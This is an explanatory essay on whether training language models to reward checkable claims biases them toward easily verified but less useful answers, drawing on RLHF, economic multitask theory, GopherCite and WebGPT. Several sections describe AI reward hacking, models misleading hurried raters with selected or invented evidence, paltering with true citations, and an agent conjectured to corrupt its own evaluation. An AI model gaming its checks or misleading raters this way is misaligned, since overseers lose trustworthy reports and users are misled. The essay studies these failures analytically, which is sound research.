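# Whether rewarding checkability biases AI toward easily verified but less useful content

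## What it means to reward checkability, and what the worry is

Checkability is how easily a person, a program or a weaker AI model can establish whether an output is correct. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can train for it by giving a model a higher score, called a reward, for claims that survive a check. The aim is to keep models from learning merely to sound right. The worry is that a model trained this way will favor what is easy to verify over what the reader most needs, which may be a judgment that no source can settle.

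This drift is called the streetlight effect, after a joke about a man who lost something elsewhere but looks for it under a streetlight because the light is better there. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the joke to the Boston Herald of May 24, 1924.

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks a chatbot whether to switch to a particular payroll supplier, and pastes in her present contract. Answer A lists ten facts about the new supplier, each with a citation, such as its price per employee, founding year, security certificates and compatible accounting software. Anyone can confirm these in a few minutes. Answer B gives three facts: the new supplier is cheaper, the present contract has eleven months to run, and leaving early means paying a fee. It then concludes that the contract makes switching now a mistake. This conclusion is the only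 sentence in either answer that addresses her question, but nobody can confirm it by checking a source, because it depends on how much the fee and the disruption matter to this firm compared with savings that haven't happened yet. It is a hard-to-check judgment, meaning a recommendation, weighting, causal reading or forecast that no source or test can settle at the time of rating.

### How a reward shapes a model

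A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it continues a prompt instead of answering it. Further training turns it into an assistant. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score and is adjusted accordingly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that starts with no information about its task. It switches the heater on or off, receives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise, and over many rounds shifts toward the choices that earned points. The rule it uses to choose is called its policy.

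For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the action is a whole answer, and a single score covers that answer. The training software samples several answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer sampled from π, and r is the reward. The KL term measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The formula has no separate term for truth or usefulness, so anything the firm's owner needs has to come from r or from what the starting model already does.

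One source for r is human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters read pairs of answers and pick the better one. Raters are too slow to score every answer that training produces, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a numerical score. Developers assume that a rater prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning used about 31,000 more.

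The other source is an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert co-wrote, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a setup in which a checking function replaces the reward model and returns a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns the reward if its final answer is 77. A model asked for a program earns it if the program passes unit tests, which are short trials whose correct outputs the developer already knows.

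Both kinds of score are proxy rewards, meaning that they stand in for the quality people want. A reward model imitates the judgments of hired raters, who themselves stand in for eventual users. Under strong optimization, the proxy keeps rising while quality stagnates or falls, which is called reward hacking. Lambert describes the usual course of such a run. Quality improves at first, then peaks and declines while the training score keeps climbing, and the model produces long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful.

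Automatic checks are harder to game. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model will still exploit any gap in a set of unit tests by writing programs that pass but don't generalize. It also claims that automatic checks eliminate the risk, since a model cannot trick a compiler. The warning is the better guide, because a compiler can reliably check whether code compiles, but code that compiles can still be useless. Likewise, a program that compared each of A's citations with its source might measure citation accuracy perfectly, but citation accuracy would still be only a proxy for the quality of A's advice about payroll.

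### Why raters fall for apparent support

Human raters could in principle reward B for its judgment, but they can also reward apparent support, evidence or presentation that makes a claim convincing whether or not it would survive a check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that tend to be lumped together as "human feedback". The first is the correctness that developers want, which experts without a time limit can establish. The second is the approval of a rater with only a few minutes, who takes shortcuts and tends to forgive errors in an assertive or lengthy answer. The third is the automatic imitation of that rater, which training actually uses and which copies the rater's weaknesses. When the researchers trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model built from public votes on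 chatbots, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points but correctness hardly changed. Trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

Citations can work the same way. *Search Arena* (2025) found that, on a public platform where users compare answers from AI search tools, irrelevant citations were associated with users' votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that in literature reviews, answers with many citations tended to beat selective, interpretive ones, which is close to A beating B.

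Other raters behave differently, though. The researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025) preferred answers with relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of those votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* and found that having more citations slightly hurt an answer. With length, content and variety of sources held constant, an increase of one standard deviation lowered its chance of winning by 3.5 points. These voters had access to the cited sources. So we can't assume that ten citation marks would win over every rater. They seem more likely to win over a hurried rater who knows nothing about payroll.

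### The case for rewarding checkability

If approval is that easy to win, a developer will want a reward that apparent support can't earn. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, propose training a model to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, can judge correctly. They define checkability by two conditions. Completeness requires that the helpful model always produce correct solutions and that the verifier accept them. Soundness requires that the verifier reject every incorrect solution, including those from a model of the same family trained to fool it. No real verifier is perfect, so they aim to approximate both conditions. Soundness separates checkability from apparent support, because a merely convincing answer would be just as convincing if it were false. The small verifier stands in for people, who may one day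 have to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. The method sacrifices some accuracy, a loss they call a legibility tax.

The proposal depends on checking being easier than solving, as it is with a sudoku. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, lists what makes a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. The essay's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It also gives examples of solutions that are harder to check than to propose. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy for most people would take years.

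B's judgment that switching now is a mistake is hard to check, like the diet example. Two competent accountants might disagree about it, and the firm will never see how the year would have gone had it chosen differently. The definitions that Kirchner and colleagues give assume that every problem has a single, known right answer, which suits school mathematics but not this question. A reward based strictly on checks must therefore either leave B's last sentence out of the score or count it as a failed claim.

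### Three separate failures

The choice between those two treatments matters. Suppose one developer rewards the number of claims that pass the check, and another rewards the share that pass, counting the judgment as a failure.

| Answer | Claims | Claims that pass | Reward by number | Reward by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten facts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| B: three facts and the judgment | 4 | 3 | 3 | 75% |
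| B without the judgment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

With a reward by number, A wins easily, and the cheapest way to improve B is to add the supplier's founding year. This is the failure of favoring easy claims. Many of the additions will be filler claims, which evidence supports but which don't address the question. The judgment costs nothing under this reward, but it earns nothing either, and it competes for space with sentences that do earn something. (Economists have a formal model of the same shift of effort in employees whose pay depends on the measurable part of a job.)

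Rewarding the share of claims that can be checked removes the incentive to write more but creates one to leave things out. Deleting the one sentence that answers the question raises B's score from 75% to 100%. Omitting hard-to-check judgments is a different failure from padding, since the shortened B has no filler. It gives three relevant facts but no advice. An owner who knows payroll contracts could draw the conclusion herself, but one who doesn't may never see that the leaving fee is the fact that matters.

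An answer can also pass every check and mislead. Suppose a version of A states, truthfully and with citations, that the replacement charges a fifth less per employee, that setup is free, and that most customers move within two weeks, but omits the fee for ending the present contract. The owner will probably conclude that switching saves money this year, which may be false. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and neither reward in the table would detect it, because each claim passes its check. This is worse for the reader than plain omission, because an owner who receives three facts and no advice at least knows she still has to decide, whereas here she holds a wrong belief backed by good citations.

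Fixing one of these failures won't necessarily fix the others. Penalizing irrelevance would remove the founding year but wouldn't restore the judgment. Requiring a recommendation at the end would produce one, but it might be bad, and the misleading version of A could meet the requirement by recommending the switch.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish that trained models behave this way. Developers can combine a check with other rewards, and the KL term keeps a model close to its earlier behavior. If that behavior includes giving advice, a modest amount of training on checks might not change it.

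### The opposite case

A has much in its favor. B's judgment may be wrong, and a model can produce the same confident sentence whether or not it has weighed the contract. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI system's explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the recommendation. In their example, if a system only reports that a maze has a way through, the user has to trust it blindly, ignore it, or solve the maze herself, but if it draws the path, she can check it at a glance. They tabulate 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, person and system together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the pair had also beaten either alone when the person saw just the recommendation and a confidence score. On this view, an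 unverifiable judgment about payroll is worth little to the owner even if it is right, because she can't tell that it is.

Fok and Weld also hold that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. If so, a model that said only what its users could verify would be little help with most decisions. But they treat verification as a matter of degree, and B is partly verifiable. The owner can find the end date and the leaving fee in her own contract within a minute, and then she has to weigh them. Rewarding checkable grounds could improve an answer like B, provided the reward did not also penalize the conclusion. How often real rewards achieve this is an empirical question.

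### What evidence would show a bias

The check's score can't show whether training has caused this bias, because it should rise in any successful training run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends evaluating the final system with human judgments held out from training, which here would need to be judgments of usefulness. A researcher would ask the model the same questions before and after checkability training, and preferably also ask a copy trained without the checkability reward, because reinforcement learning changes length and tone for other reasons too. If usefulness rises along with the check score, there is no sign of the bias. If usefulness stays flat while the check score rises, the model has hacked its reward, and if usefulness falls, the streetlight worry has some support. To tell the three failures apart, the researcher would also need to count filler claims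 and recommendations, and ask readers what they concluded.

Wen and colleagues used a before-and-after design of this kind to measure correctness, with 250 questions per task. Usefulness is harder to measure because it has no gold label, and the choice of judge can decide the result. Raters with three minutes might find A's ten citations very useful, which would hide the loss of usefulness. Judges with time, access to the sources and some knowledge of payroll would be better. It would be better still to measure whether owners who read answers like B went on to make better decisions than owners who read answers like A. A judge model that scores usefulness by counting supported claims would not be independent, because it would repeat the original check.

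## The economic argument that effort moves to what is measured

The main theoretical reason to expect a streetlight effect comes from the economics of employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. Their opening example was a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and so preferred a fixed salary.

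### An agent with several tasks

The model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears the cost of that effort. The principal sees only noisy measurements of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on each measurement. The agent therefore adds effort to a task until the extra commission from one more unit of effort equals the cost of supplying it.

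The best commission depends on how the agent's effort on one task affects the difficulty of the others. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes additional effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. For a teacher with a fixed number of hours, test drill and essay writing are substitutes. If drilling arithmetic makes problem-solving easier to teach, those two are complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) compares these relationships to those between different qualities of a language model's output.

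Suppose the employer can measure the teaching of basic skills (task 1) without error but can't measure the teaching of higher-order thinking (task 2) at all. The best commission on task 1 is then

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much effort on task 2 raises its own marginal cost. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½, the best commission is ½. If the tasks are complements and the ratio is −½, the best commission is 1½. Noise in the measurement lowers the best commission when the agent dislikes risk.

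Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the job is worth nothing to her without the unmeasured part, and that the contractor can move attention freely between the two. Under these assumptions, even a small bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his attention into being punctual, so the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus.

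Weakening the incentive on the measured task helps only if the agent has some other reason to do the unmeasured one. That condition holds in the model because the contractor doesn't mind a certain amount of work and, under a fixed wage, will divide it as the homeowner asks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose separating the tasks, so that one worker does everything that is easy to measure, under strong incentives, and another does the rest. A developer could similarly train one model to collect payroll facts under a strict check and not apply that check to the model that gives advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that tasks can't always be separated, since a worker paid by the piece can always work faster by taking less care.

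The cited evidence is about contracts. In the electronics industry, the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force instead of using independent representatives was how hard it was to measure individual salespeople's results. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither directly shows a worker neglecting the unmeasured part of a job.

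### From contracts to reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this reasoning to AI. They compare a reward function to a contract. Nearly all contracts leave some outcomes out, sometimes because no court could verify them at reasonable cost. Similarly, AI developers can't build a working reward for some qualities. In the paper's example, a developer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can hardly reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. The reward for arriving quickly may therefore have to be weaker than it could be, and in some cases a developer should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

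The analogy is weak in one respect, because an employee has her own interests, whereas a developer chooses an AI system's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that a conflict arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people want, even if the system never gets tired or bored. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework.

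Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave a mathematical version of this argument in which the system optimizes only its reward. People value several attributes of the world, the reward includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the optimization converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum. The loss can be arbitrarily large if those minimums are low enough and gains elsewhere can't offset unlimited losses on the omitted attributes. In their illustration, a recommendation system optimizes ad revenue and engagement quality but not content diversity or community well-being. Total value rises at first and then falls, so a short training run could look like a success. They show that, in theory, a designer can avoid the decline by revising the reward periodically.

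### Wang and Huang's proposition

Language models probably fall between the contractor who follows instructions and the system that cares only about its reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this middle case. Their main result rests on four assumptions, which they call axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
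- The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide.

They add that the user's total value is a weighted sum of the qualities, with a positive weight wᵢ on each, and that quality rises with effort at a diminishing rate. The agent behaves as if it maximized a similar sum with different weights, called effective weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers
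- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it doesn't cover

Wang and Huang assume that rᵢ, the reward on quality i, is positive. λ, which is between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the evaluation. The rest comes from the user's true values, which the agent has internalized. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing how a model behaves with and without evaluation, but they don't claim that the model literally computes this sum.

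Under Proposition 1, the agent puts no more effort into an uncovered quality than the best allocation would, and strictly less if both allocations give every quality some effort. The agent's allocation also differs from the best one, so the user gets less value than the same budget could have produced.

The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for an uncovered quality and higher for a covered one, because the reward adds to its weight. With a fixed budget, only relative weights matter. If the quality with the lowest ratio gained effort, every other quality would have to gain effort too, and the total would exceed the budget, so the uncovered qualities must lose effort. Since the best allocation is unique, any other is worse. The second and third parts also need every quality to receive some effort, because if the best allocation already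 ignored the uncovered quality, the agent could ignore it too without loss.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose an answer's value to the payroll customer is the quality of its facts plus the quality of its judgment. Each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the model has 100 units of effort. The best split is 50/50, which gives a value of 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14.

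If a developer rewards only facts, with a weight of 1, and half of the model's motivation comes from that reward, the effective weights are 1 for facts and 0.5 for judgment. When quality grows with the square root of effort, effort divides in proportion to the squares of the weights. That ratio is 1 to 0.25, so facts get 80% of the effort and judgment gets 20%. If nine tenths of the motivation comes from the reward, the weights are 1 and 0.1, and judgment gets about 1% of the effort.

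For comparison, suppose that the developer instead rewards polish, such as a confident tone and neat formatting, which impresses raters but is worth nothing to the customer. (This case falls outside Proposition 1, which requires every quality to have some value.)

| What is rewarded | Share of motivation from the reward | Effort on facts | Effort on judgment | Effort on polish | Value to the customer |
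|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.14 |
| Facts | one half | 80 | 20 | 0 | 13.42 |
| Facts | nine tenths | 99 | 1 | 0 | 10.95 |
| Polish | one half | 33 | 33 | 33 | 11.55 |
| Polish | nine tenths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 97.6 | 2.2 |

Rewarding facts reduces the answer's value to the customer by 5% at a reward strength of one half and by 23% at nine tenths. Rewarding polish reduces it by 18% and 84%. A checkability reward that distorts the answer can therefore still beat a reward for apparent support, because the effort it attracts produces something the customer can use. This comparison holds only when the rewards are equally strong. A strong reward for facts yields a value of 10.95, less than the 11.55 from a moderate reward for polish, so a developer who trusted a check and trained much harder on it could lose the advantage.

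*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a whole economy in which an AI agent divides a fixed capacity between useful work and raising a score that its owner doesn't value, for example by passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. Owners can pay for verification, but more of it doesn't necessarily make people better off. When every firm verifies more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly offsets the gain.

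Adding the two qualities together also makes the loss from rewarding facts look small. Even an answer with no judgment would score 10 out of 14.14, because facts count on their own. The owner in the payroll case might disagree, because facts she can't interpret don't help her decide. Multiplying the two qualities, so that each is worthless without the other, is closer to the case of the building contractor, whose punctuality was worth nothing without the rest. The 50/50, 80/20 and 99/1 splits would then give 50, 40 and about 10, and the loss at 99/1 would be 80% instead of 23%.

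### What Wang and Huang prove and what they conjecture

Wang and Huang conclude from Proposition 1 that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", whatever the training method. They prove the proposition only for their model, ran no experiment, and list empirical tests as future work. Reports of models gaming unit tests cannot supply the missing evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats neglect of unmeasured qualities and exploitation of tests as separate mechanisms, and warns against combining them into one rate. Experiments that rewarded true claims or checklist items bear on the prediction more directly, and some of them found that quality fell elsewhere.

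Wang and Huang's other proposals are less well supported. They define a distortion index for each quality, its effective weight divided by its true weight, and claim that a developer could compute it before releasing a model. In the example, when λ is one half, the index is 1 for facts and 0.5 for judgment. If the qualities have equal true weights and effort improves each of them in the same way, a quality with a higher index does get more effort. They also claim that a covered quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort, but this is wrong when the budget is fixed. If the reward weight on facts is 0.9 and λ is one half, the index for facts is 0.95, yet facts get 78 units where the best split gives them 50. A developer would have to compare the indices with one another, not with 1. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, offers an index based on the same theory but calculates it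 from the number of tests aimed at each quality, so it measures something different.

Computing the index also requires knowing how much of a model's behavior comes from the reward. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) instead assumes that the designer doesn't know the AI system's preferences.

Proposition 2 is about agents, AI systems that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. It adds a fifth axiom, that a fixed fraction of the possible pairs of tools creates new qualities to evaluate. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. It follows that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities covered falls toward zero. Wang and Huang then claim that the distortion grows as coverage falls, and cite Proposition 1, which doesn't establish this. Suppose the worked example had 100 equally important qualities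 and a reward on one of them, with λ at one half. The loss would be about 0.5%, compared with 5% when the reward covers one of two, because the single rewarded quality would attract only a small part of the budget.

The paper states as a corollary that wider evaluation and better-internalized values reinforce each other, but it gives an intuition rather than a proof. It also conjectures that beyond some level of capability an agent will spend effort making its own evaluation less accurate, and that more capable agents could then leave people worse off.

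### What changes under other assumptions

Wang and Huang compare the trained model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training. Their formula attributes any motivation that doesn't come from the reward to the user's true values, so a model with no reward would already be perfect, which no real starting model is. Suppose a model starts by putting too little effort into facts, with 20% going to facts and 80% elsewhere, for a value of 13.42. A reward on facts that supplies half of its motivation would move the split to about 69/31 and raise the value to 13.87. This is still below the ideal model's 14.14, as Proposition 1 requires, but the customer would be better off than before training. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't establish whether training on checks makes answers less useful than they were.

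The worked example also assumes that effort on facts does nothing for judgment. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their main model treats all tasks as equal substitutes and leaves out complements. But finding the leaving fee is part of judging whether to leave. If a quarter of the effort spent on facts also counts as effort on judgment, the best split is 76/24, worth 15.28. With a reward on facts at either strength, the model puts everything into facts, which is worth 15.00, a loss of less than 2%. If half of the effort carries over, even the best allocation puts everything into facts, and the loss disappears. Wang and Huang recognize this kind of spillover, but they go too far in saying that it only weakens the distortion unless the qualities are perfectly correlated.

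How much the rewarded research improves the model's advice depends on which facts earn the reward. Finding out when the contract ends helps the model advise the owner, unlike finding out when the supplier was founded. A reward that counts each fact as one supported claim doesn't favor the useful one, so the spillover to the model's advice will be weakest where filler claims take the least effort to produce.

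A reward might also increase total effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom let the agent choose how hard to work, whereas Wang and Huang fix the budget. For a language model, more effort could mean more computation before answering. In the example, 11% more effort would offset the lost value at one half, and 67% more would do so at nine tenths, but most of the recovery would come from better facts. Restoring judgment to its original 50 units would require raising the budget from 100 to 250 at one half and to about 5,000 at nine tenths. Extra computation also doesn't give the owner more time or patience to read.

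Extra effort doesn't help if the reward penalizes judgment, as it does when a developer rewards the share of claims that pass a check and counts an uncheckable recommendation as a failure. Wang and Huang's model excludes this case by assuming positive rewards, but the same formula covers it. With λ at one half and a reward weight of −1 on judgment, the effective weight on judgment is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0, so the AI gives no judgment however large its budget.

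The most direct remedy is a second reward that covers judgment. If it matched the reward on facts, the split would return to 50/50 at any strength of training. Even with half the weight of the reward on facts, it would bring the value from 10.95 back to 13.58 at a training strength of nine tenths. But the developer has to reward judgment itself, and a rater who can't assess advice may instead reward how confidently the model gives it. In the example, a second reward that went entirely to polish would lower the value from 10.95 to 8.15, leaving the customer worse off than with the check alone. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, hurried raters' approval rose while correctness hardly changed, which suggests that this danger is realistic.

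## Verified quotations that pass the check and still mislead

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a language model that the AI company DeepMind trained to attach an exact quotation from a web page to its answers. Its developers wanted users and raters to be able to judge an answer without researching it themselves. GopherCite is an early case of a reward that depended partly on a check, and its developers found that an answer could pass the check and still be false.

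### How the researchers trained GopherCite

GopherCite started from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The system sent each question to Google Search and gave the model text from the resulting pages. The model then wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quotation in a fixed, machine-readable format. The software let the model quote only text that appeared word for word in the page, so the model could not invent a source's words. People had to judge whether the quotation supported the claim.

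Paid raters judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported". The instructions for "supported" read, "The evidence must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true." An answer failed this second test if the rater happened to know it was false or needed more information to be convinced. Raters then chose between two answers to the same question, taking both judgments and some secondary criteria into account.

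Training ran in a loop:

1. The researchers prompted Gopher with a few examples, collected tens of thousands of candidate answers, and kept about 5,000 that raters considered good.
2. They briefly trained Gopher to imitate these answers, which taught it the quotation format.
3. They trained a smaller reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer raters would prefer, and whether an answer was both supported and plausible.
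4. They used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model.
5. They sent new answers to the raters and started again.

The system could also write up to 64 answers to a question and show the one that the reward model scored highest. The researchers tested it on 115 short factual questions and on 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both supported and plausible.

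| Training | Answers per question | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | One | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | One | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Imitation only | Best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | Best of 64 (factual) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Each figure is uncertain by six to eight points. Human-written answers to the factual questions, paired with passages people picked from Wikipedia, scored 83.5%. GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best answer had a low reward score. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations passed.

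None of these ratings measured usefulness. The closest substitute is a comparison with popular Reddit answers that contained links. Raters preferred answers from the best version of GopherCite 42.9% of the time. They preferred answers from Gopher without this training, accompanied by quotations that a program had matched to them, 35.8% of the time. So there is no sign that training made people like the answers less, but this is weak evidence against a bias toward easily verified but less useful content, because the reward model had learned to predict the same kind of preference.

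One GopherCite example looks like a small streetlight effect. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted this claim from a page of strawberry facts. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible. On the explanatory questions, the reinforcement-trained model's answers were also plausible less often when the reward model chose from more candidates. Stronger selection for the reward apparently made answers somewhat less relevant, even though the reward was meant to cover both relevance and support.

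### Supported answers that were untrue

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and collected two sets of ratings for the same answers. For the first set, raters saw each answer with its quotation and applied the usual rules. For the second, they saw each answer without its quotation, next to the dataset's correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was literally true of the real world.

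Raters found 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% true. Even if every true answer was also supported, at least 36.9% of all answers, or about three in five of those that passed the check, were supported but false.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted a page that gives this as the drink's slogan. The quotation is exact and the page is accurate. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, but also as untrue. Their comments suggest they knew Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. They marked the answer as supported because the rule they were applying didn't distinguish slogans from facts.

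Menick and colleagues saw a deeper problem in this case. A true answer would have needed a page stating that Red Bull does not give people wings, and if no such page turns up, the model has nothing to quote. GopherCite did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because there are articles debunking the 10% myth. Requiring a quotation for every answer therefore puts common-sense claims at a disadvantage, because often nobody has written them down.

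These figures show that a large share of answers can be supported by their quotations and still be false when the questions are chosen to separate support from truth. They don't show that training for quotations made the model less truthful. Gopher without quotations gave true answers more often (31.0%) but informative ones less often, and the share that were both was nearly the same without quotations (21.2%) as with them (22.2%). The version of GopherCite in this test had learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and picked the best of 16 answers.

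### Choosing which evidence to quote

A model can also mislead with accurate, relevant quotations by leaving others out. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had raised this possibility a few months earlier. It describes a version of the language model GPT-3 that searched the web and collected passages to support its answers. The researchers trained it on people's comparisons between answers with references, and warned that this rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. OpenAI wrote in its post about the system that a sufficiently capable model would do this, and that there were already signs of it.

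WebGPT showed only modest signs of having learned to persuade raters. It usually accepted a question's premise, but a model that searches for support for a premise will collect one-sided evidence even if it hasn't learned to persuade anyone. WebGPT also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues thought this was because their instructions and the search engine's filtering favored reliable sources. GopherCite, by contrast, passed pages to the model regardless of source. The two projects also used different models and rating procedures, so the gap between WebGPT's 54% and GopherCite's 22% may have other causes too.

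To see how much selection can matter, suppose ten independent studies have tested a treatment, and four came out positive and six negative. A study comes out positive with probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Before reading any of the studies, a reader thinks the treatment is as likely to work as not. Each positive study then multiplies the odds that it works by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each negative study by 3/7.

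With all ten studies, the odds that the treatment works are (7/3)⁴ × (3/7)⁶ = 9/49, a probability of about 16%. With only the four positive ones, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If a model quotes only the four positive studies, a reader who takes them for the whole record will be nearly certain that the treatment works, when it probably doesn't.

Every quotation in that answer passes the check, so a reward based on the number or share of verified claims would not reflect the omission. GopherCite's reward could not have reflected the missing studies either, unless a rater already knew of them. Its reward model received only the question, the answer and the quotation GopherCite had selected, because the researchers wanted it to have the same information as the raters.

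The most informative sentence here, that four of ten studies found a benefit, is harder to check than any of the four quotations. Unless a review article gives the tally, a rater would have to find and read all ten studies. Menick and colleagues list statistical claims among those that a brief quotation can't support, along with negative ones such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Requiring a short quotation for each claim therefore discourages the statement that would correct the reader's impression.

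### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have an argument that this kind of selection should fail. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, about sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. Suppose every payroll supplier has an audited reliability score from 1 to 5, all five scores are equally common, and customers know this. A supplier can publish its score or withhold it, but can't publish a false one.

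If customers assumed that a silent supplier was average, with a score of 3, suppliers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing their scores. The silent suppliers would then have scores of 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so a supplier with a 3 would also gain by publishing. That would lower the average to 1.5, and a supplier with a 2 would publish too. Only a supplier with a 1 would have no reason to publish, so customers could infer its score from its silence.

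The same reasoning protects a reader who knows that ten studies exist, that the model has found all ten, and that it will quote any that favor the treatment. If she sees four positive quotations, she infers that the other six studies were negative and arrives at 16%, so omitting them doesn't mislead her. The argument assumes that people can withhold evidence but can't forge it, so it requires something like verified quotation.

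A reader's skepticism can't fully correct for selective quotation when she doesn't know how much evidence exists. Suppose she knows that the model quotes every positive study, and she thinks it equally likely that there are four studies or ten, whether or not the treatment works. Four positive quotations might then be a complete record or a selection from a mostly negative one. Weighing both possibilities gives her a probability of about 57% that the treatment works. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that ten studies exist, she arrives at 89%. Both figures are far above the 16% she would reach if she knew there were ten, because she has to allow for the chance that nothing is missing.

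Her skepticism also works against an honest model. If there are only four studies and all are positive, the right answer is 97%, but a reader who suspects there may be ten still reaches only 57%. The model can't easily correct this, since no quotation establishes that there are no other studies.

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. A buyer might suspect that other charts would favor a different model, but she would have to know something about furnaces to ask for them. A chatbot's user is usually in the same position, because she asked her question to find out what evidence there is.

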